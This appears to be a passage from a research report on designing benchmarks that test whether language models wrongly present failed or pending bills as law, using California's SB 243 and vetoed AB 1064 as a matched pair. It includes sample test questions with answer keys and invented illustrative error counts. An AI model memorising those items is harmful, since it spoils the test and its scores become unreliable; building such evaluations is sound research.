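When a model can consult an archive, gaps in the archive matter more than the model's ability to read it. Ordinary software can look up the status in a complete record, so a judge is needed only when the record is incomplete, and the judge may then treat a missing entry as confirmation. Legislative files carry a similar risk because a bill's last recorded action may not show that it lapsed. Giving a judge the bill's derived status would probably be safer than giving it the last recorded action.

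The RFC index worked well as a source of ground truth because its publisher records each replacement. The same researchers had first tried to build their test from 111 Indian documents on rooftop solar power, which had no official list of changes. An AI system extracted 186 links between old and new clauses. Two of the researchers checked 34 of the links and found that 5 described no change. People who reviewed the answer key, which was also built with AI, disagreed with it in 18 of 60 cases. The researchers dropped those cases and based none of their main conclusions on the solar documents.

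Even a publisher's record can produce debatable answers. All four judges flagged the decoy about RFC 6810, the router protocol. RFC 8210 describes a newer version, so someone who asks which document specifies the protocol might reasonably want the newer one. The question "Has another RFC replaced RFC 6810?" would avoid the problem, because the answer is in the index.

The RFC study is a test of stale status because it measures whether judges notice that a document has been superseded. Every document in it had already become an RFC, so a judge that mistook every Internet-Draft for a finished standard could still have scored perfectly. No published study appears to have tested models on expired drafts, rejected PEPs, or whether an Informational RFC is a standard, although the Datatracker, the PEP file and the RFC index already contain most of the answers.

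## How should a test of status be built and scored?

A test of false enactment has to include laws as well as failed and pending bills. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never calling anything a law.

### Choosing the measures

Researchers should choose bills by their final status, because a random sample would contain too few laws. A workable test might use 400 enacted laws, 100 pending bills and 300 bills that were rejected, lapsed or withdrawn. Existing collections contain few vetoed bills, but official records list many. For example, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2025) for October 13, 2025 lists 21 Assembly bills that the governor vetoed.

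Every question also needs an as-of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. They argue that a legal benchmark must record each question's date and grade answers against the law on that date. For bills, this means saving a copy of the official records as they stood on the question's date.

*AI-Voyager* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about AI legislation, uses a saved collection of this kind, with 2,166 groups of bills. Its developers fixed their 360 test questions before they assessed any system's answers, so they couldn't drop questions that a favored system got wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the questions and reference answers, with supporting passages from the source documents. A test of status should instead take its answers from each bill's official history, because a bill's text usually doesn't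 show what happened to it.

The next step is to match each enacted law with a failed bill on the same topic, from the same legislature and year, and with similar press coverage. Researchers should count only articles published before the final decision, because passing a bill attracts more coverage. Without matching, the laws would probably be better known than the failed bills, and a model could do well by calling every bill it recognized a law. The items built from the RFC index blocked similar shortcuts.

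Matching failed bills to laws by amount of coverage probably selects bills that got unusually far, so the matched bills won't represent the thousands that die in committee unnoticed. The test should also include some of those unnoticed bills and report their results separately.

### A matched pair in four forms

California's SB 243 and AB 1064 make a good test pair. Both dealt with children's use of companion chatbots, AI systems designed for ongoing social conversation, and the legislature passed both in September 2025. The governor signed SB 243 on October 13, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), and vetoed AB 1064 the same day.

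*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) covered both decisions. The match isn't perfect, because AB 1064 was the stricter bill and some national coverage, such as Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), focused on the veto.

Trackers and announcements can also mislead. AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as "proposed and/or enacted" but now defunct, which would also fit a repealed law. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), dated October 13, lists SB 53 among the signed bills, with only an asterisk to show that the governor had signed it earlier.

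The questions below use June 1, 2026 as their as-of date. A later date would cause trouble because California has since enacted a third bill, SB 1119, which covers some of the same ground as AB 1064. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the governor signed it on September 10. After that, a model could correctly describe some of AB 1064's ideas as law. The date of a source also needs care, because *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's announcement that SB 1119 had passed, called the bill a "law" in places before the governor had signed it.

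The table gives the questions about SB 243. The questions about AB 1064 are identical except for the bill number and the text supplied for the summary. The details of SB 243 come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Form | Question | Correct answer for SB 243 | Correct answer for AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | As of June 1, 2026, had California's SB 243 (2025–26 session) become law? | Yes. The governor signed it on October 13, 2025. | No. The governor vetoed it on October 13, 2025. |
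| Question that presupposes enactment | It is June 1, 2026. How much can a family recover if a company violates California's SB 243 (2025–26 session)? | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. | Nothing, because it never became law. It would have allowed actual and punitive damages. |
| Summary | Summarize this text of California's SB 243 (2025–26 session) for a newsletter dated June 1, 2026. | SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. | AB 1064, which the governor vetoed, would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. |
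| Advice | It is June 1, 2026. Teenagers in California use our companion chatbot. What do we need to do about SB 243 (2025–26 session)? | Among other things, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is AI. | Nothing, because the governor vetoed it. But SB 243 does apply to you. |

For the summary, researchers should supply the final text of each bill without any heading that gives its status. Under AB 1064's text, a company "shall not" offer such chatbots to children, so a careless summary could easily begin "California bars companies from". A model that doesn't know about the veto could still avoid the error by writing "the bill would bar" or by noting that the text doesn't show whether the bill became law.

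A second version of the summary could use Lima-Strong's article, which reports both outcomes. If a model then described AB 1064 as law, it would have either misread the article or left out the veto when summarizing it.

Direct questions alone would probably miss many errors, because models challenge false claims less often when a request presupposes them. If every direct question asks whether a bill passed, a model that tends to answer "yes" will get every enacted law right, so half should ask whether the bill failed. Researchers should ask each direct, presupposing and advice question once with search and once without.

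### The error table

Each answer goes into a table that compares the true status with the status the model gave. "Dead" here means rejected, lapsed or withdrawn. The counts are invented and cover one form of question, asked about 800 measures.

| True status | Presented as enacted | Presented as pending | Presented as dead | No clear status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 340 (correct) | 24 (missed enactment, also stale) | 12 (missed enactment) | 24 (abstention) | 400 |
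| Pending | 6 (false enactment) | 80 (correct) | 4 (other error) | 10 (abstention) | 100 |
| Dead | 14 (false enactment) | 36 (stale status) | 220 (correct) | 30 (abstention) | 300 |

Each rate has its own denominator:

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False enactment | Pending or dead measures presented as enacted ÷ all pending or dead measures | 20 ÷ 400 = 5% |
| Missed enactment | Enacted measures presented as pending or dead ÷ all enacted measures | 36 ÷ 400 = 9% |
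| Stale status | Enacted or dead measures presented as pending ÷ all enacted or dead measures | 60 ÷ 700 = 8.6% |
| Abstention | Answers with no clear status ÷ all answers | 64 ÷ 800 = 8% |

Adding the rates together would double-count 24 answers, which are both missed enactments and stale. A test that included repealed laws would need another row. Errors about whether a law is in force also need a separate count. For example, a model might tell a company in June 2026 to file an annual report under SB 243, but Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* dates that duty to July 1, 2027.

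A model that always abstained would have a false enactment rate of zero, so researchers should also report the rate among answers that gave a status. In the example, that rate is 20 of 360, or 5.6%.

Whether an abstention is a good answer depends on the information the model had. If the governor decided after the model's training cutoff and the model can't search, "I don't know" is the best answer. If the user has pasted in an article reporting the veto, the same answer is a failure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) similarly argues for grading whether a model's uncertainty suits the information available to it, because a simple correctness check treats confident and cautious mistakes alike. Giving no credit for caution could also encourage errors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, citing Kalai and colleagues, notes that hallucinations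 can result from evaluations that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose 40 of 1,000 bills become law. A program that always answers "not enacted" is right about the other 960, so its accuracy is 96% even though it misses all 40 laws.

Now suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of the enacted bills and wrongly presents 10% of the rest as enacted. It labels 132 bills as enacted, but only 36 of them are, so 73% of those labels are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 96% a program would score by labeling every bill as not enacted.

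The same model would look much better on a test with equal numbers of laws and failed bills. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of enacted bills it recognizes and *f* its false enactment rate, the share of its "enacted" answers that are wrong is:

f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + rb]

The next table applies this formula to several base rates, keeping *r* at 90% and *f* at 10%.

| Share of bills enacted | "Enacted" answers that are wrong |
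|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all bills in Congress) | 84% |
| 4% (the example above) | 73% |
| 13% (state AI bills in 2024) | 43% |
| 50% (a balanced test) | 10% |

A balanced test is still the right way to measure *r* and *f*, because it includes enough cases of each kind. But researchers should calculate the risk a user faces from the base rate among the bills people ask about, rather than present the 10% in the last row as that risk. Nobody seems to have measured this base rate, though it is probably higher than 2%, since people are more likely to ask about bills that got far enough to make the news.

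### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard formula for the uncertainty in a test score. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of independent questions, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a 5% false enactment rate on 400 pending or dead measures, the margin is 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. Cutting the margin to one point would take more than 1,800 measures. The formula doesn't work when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. With no errors in 400 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

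Asking about 400 bills in four forms produces 1,600 answers, but they aren't independent, because a model that wrongly treats AB 1064 as law may make the same mistake in every form. Treating the answers as independent would give a margin of error of 1.1 points for a 5% error rate, but the correct margin could be as high as 2.1. Miller recommends adjusting for groups of related questions and found that this tripled the uncertainty on one well-known reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles rephrased questions by resampling. For bills, a program would repeatedly draw bills at random, keeping each bill's answers together, and measure how much the error rate varied between draws.

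Comparisons between models are more precise when both answer the same questions. Suppose one model makes 20 false enactments on 400 measures and another makes 32, a difference of three percentage points. If researchers treat the results as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is 3.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But if both models erred on 14 of the same measures, a paired comparison cuts the margin to 2.4 points, and the difference is statistically significant.

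A model can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Miller advises asking each question several times and averaging the results, rather than making the answers steadier by reducing the model's randomness. Less randomness can change how the model behaves, and researchers would then be testing behavior that users don't encounter.

### Ignorance and confusion

A model may call AB 1064 a law because it never learned of the veto, or it may know about the veto and still get the status wrong. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates these two kinds of mistake and finds that models often answer incorrectly despite having the necessary knowledge. A model that doesn't know about the veto needs to search, while one that does may only need a reminder to check the bill's status.

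To tell the cases apart, researchers can first ask, in a separate conversation, what AB 1064 was about. The question shouldn't mention its status. They should mix in some invented bills, because a model that confidently describes those may be guessing about the real ones too. They can then compare the answer with the model's replies to the direct question and the request for advice:

| Describes the bill correctly | Direct question | Advice | Likely problem |
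|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong | Wrong | It doesn't know the bill |
| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | It knows the contents but not the outcome |
| Yes | Correct | Wrong | It knows the outcome but doesn't use it |

Asking what the governor did and when, instead of a yes-or-no question, and repeating it a few times would make lucky guesses less common.

The results should also be split by when each measure was decided relative to the model's training cutoff. One group should contain measures decided at least six months before the cutoff, so that articles about the outcome had time to accumulate. A second should contain measures decided after the cutoff, and a third should cover the six months before it. If a model with a cutoff in late September 2025 assumed that the governor signed every bill that reached him, it would be right about SB 243 and wrong about AB 1064. A tester who asked only about SB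 243 could mistake that guess for knowledge, but using the matched pair would reveal it.

### Outcomes the model may have seen

Measures decided after the cutoff are useful only if the model hasn't seen the outcomes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) studied this problem, which they call training leakage, in *Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 10,000 congressional bills introduced between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each was likely to pass the House and the Senate. All the outcomes were public when OpenAI trained the model.

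| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that passed | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o's accuracy | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 92.6% | 94.0% |
| Bills that passed and GPT-4o predicted would pass | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Bills that didn't pass but GPT-4o predicted would | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The second-to-last row gives a share of the bills that passed, and the last row a share of those that didn't.

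GPT-4o did slightly worse at these predictions than a program that always answered "no", and it missed about four fifths of the bills that passed. Ludwig and colleagues nevertheless describe the predictions as accurate and attribute the accuracy to leakage. The predictions did contain some useful information, since GPT-4o was more than six times as likely to predict passage for a bill that passed the House as for one that didn't. It could have memorized some outcomes or recognized the kinds of bill that usually pass, such as those that name post offices.

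A second experiment gives better evidence of leakage. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked it to write the rest. It reproduced 344 descriptions word for word, which suggests that they were in its training data. Some of those matches may be partly due to stock phrases, since many bill descriptions end "and for other purposes". The experiment also doesn't show that the model had memorized the outcomes.

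GPT-4o predicted that about 430 bills would pass the House, fewer than the 740 that did, so the results don't show a tendency toward false enactment. But roughly two thirds of those 430 predictions were wrong, which shows that a low error rate on failed bills can still make most predictions of passage wrong. None of these figures is a false enactment rate, because the experiment asked for forecasts, not statuses, and passing one chamber is only part of becoming law.

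Researchers can't recreate an earlier training cutoff with a prompt. When Ludwig and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after a bill's introduction, it still reproduced 330 descriptions exactly. Researchers therefore need bills decided after the model's release. Ludwig and colleagues recommend open-weight models for this purpose, because a downloaded copy doesn't change, whereas a company can update a closed model without announcing it.

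The test is meant to show whether a model learned the outcomes of measures decided before its training cutoff, so having seen those outcomes in training doesn't invalidate its answers. The risk is that later models will learn the test itself. To reduce that risk, researchers can keep some questions private and add new bills each session. Ludwig and colleagues note that many researchers advise against sending unpublished test data to closed models, whose developers may use it for training.

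### Grading free text

Software can grade answers to the direct question if the model has to choose from a list of statuses. Summaries and advice have to be read and judged, and when there are thousands of them, the judge will usually be another language model.

The judge should receive only the answer and label it with the status a reader would take from it: enacted, pending, dead or unclear. Software can then compare that label with the official record. This avoids relying on the judge's own information about whether a bill such as AB 1064 became law, which may contain the same mistakes as the answer.

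The judge's instructions must cover claims that imply the vetoed bill AB 1064 is law, such as "Companies must keep unsafe chatbots away from children under AB 1064". But the judge shouldn't flag advice to follow AB 1064 voluntarily, or "The bill bars unsafe chatbots" if the answer also mentions the veto.

A judge's mistakes matter most when the error it checks for is rare. Suppose 5% of answers contain a false enactment, and a judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. It will flag 9.25% of all answers, nearly twice the true rate.

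*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people grade some of the same answers to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of false enactments that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. Researchers can then correct the result:

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

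In the example, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which gives the true rate of 5%. The margin of error should also allow for the uncertainty in the two estimates of the judge's performance.

Judges may grade some models' answers more accurately than others'. For example, a model that hedges everything could be harder to grade than one that writes plainly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to check for this before applying one correction to every model, because a shared correction could create a false difference between models or hide a real one.

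A few hundred human-graded answers may be enough to correct for a judge's mistakes. In a separate experiment by Ludwig and colleagues, models labeled the topics of 5,000 bills. Using correct labels for only 250 of the bills largely removed the bias that the models' mistakes had caused in statistical estimates, and 125 also worked well. Rare errors need a different approach, because a random sample of 250 answers would contain only about 12 false enactments at a 5% rate, too few to measure how many the judge catches. It would be better for people to read every answer the judge flags and a few hundred of the others, then weight the results by the size of each group.

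### Which error is worse?

The harm from an error depends on who is asking. If a model tells a chatbot company that SB 243 failed, the company may break the law and owe $1,000 or more per violation. If it tells the company that AB 1064 passed, the company may spend money complying with rules that don't exist. For a parent, the second mistake could be worse, because the parent might wrongly believe that California has banned dangerous chatbots for children.

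Combining these errors into a single score requires weighting them, and the choice of weights can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has a false enactment rate of 2% and a missed enactment rate of 12%, while model B's rates are 6% and 4%. If both errors count equally, B has the lower error total, with 10 points against 14. If a false enactment counts three times as much, A has the lower total, with 18 points against 22. Researchers should publish both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

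### The trivia objection

Critics could object that a test of obscure bills measures trivia. Few people remember which bills died in a state committee, and memorizing the answer matters little if a model can look it up. On this view, a poor score would show only that the model hadn't learned facts that hardly anyone wants.

The objection doesn't hold here because the test doesn't penalize ignorance. A model makes a false enactment only if it presents the bill as law, so the reply "I don't know whether AB 1143 became law" doesn't count as one. The summary form of the test also needs little memory, because the model can describe what a bill "would" do without knowing what happened to it.

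Obscure bills can matter a great deal to the people who ask about them. AB 1143, which the governor vetoed on the same day as AB 1064, concerned a certification program for home hardening, or making houses more resistant to wildfire. Most Californians have probably never heard of it, but a builder might ask a model how to get certified under it. If the model described an application process, the builder would be less likely to notice the mistake than someone asking about a famous veto, because few news stories would contradict it.

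The objection does count against averaging all the results. How well a model remembers obscure bills is weak evidence of how it handles the bills people usually ask about, and a large set of obscure bills could dominate the average. Researchers should report results separately for bills with heavy, moderate and little press coverage. For the least-known bills, results with search matter more than results from memory.
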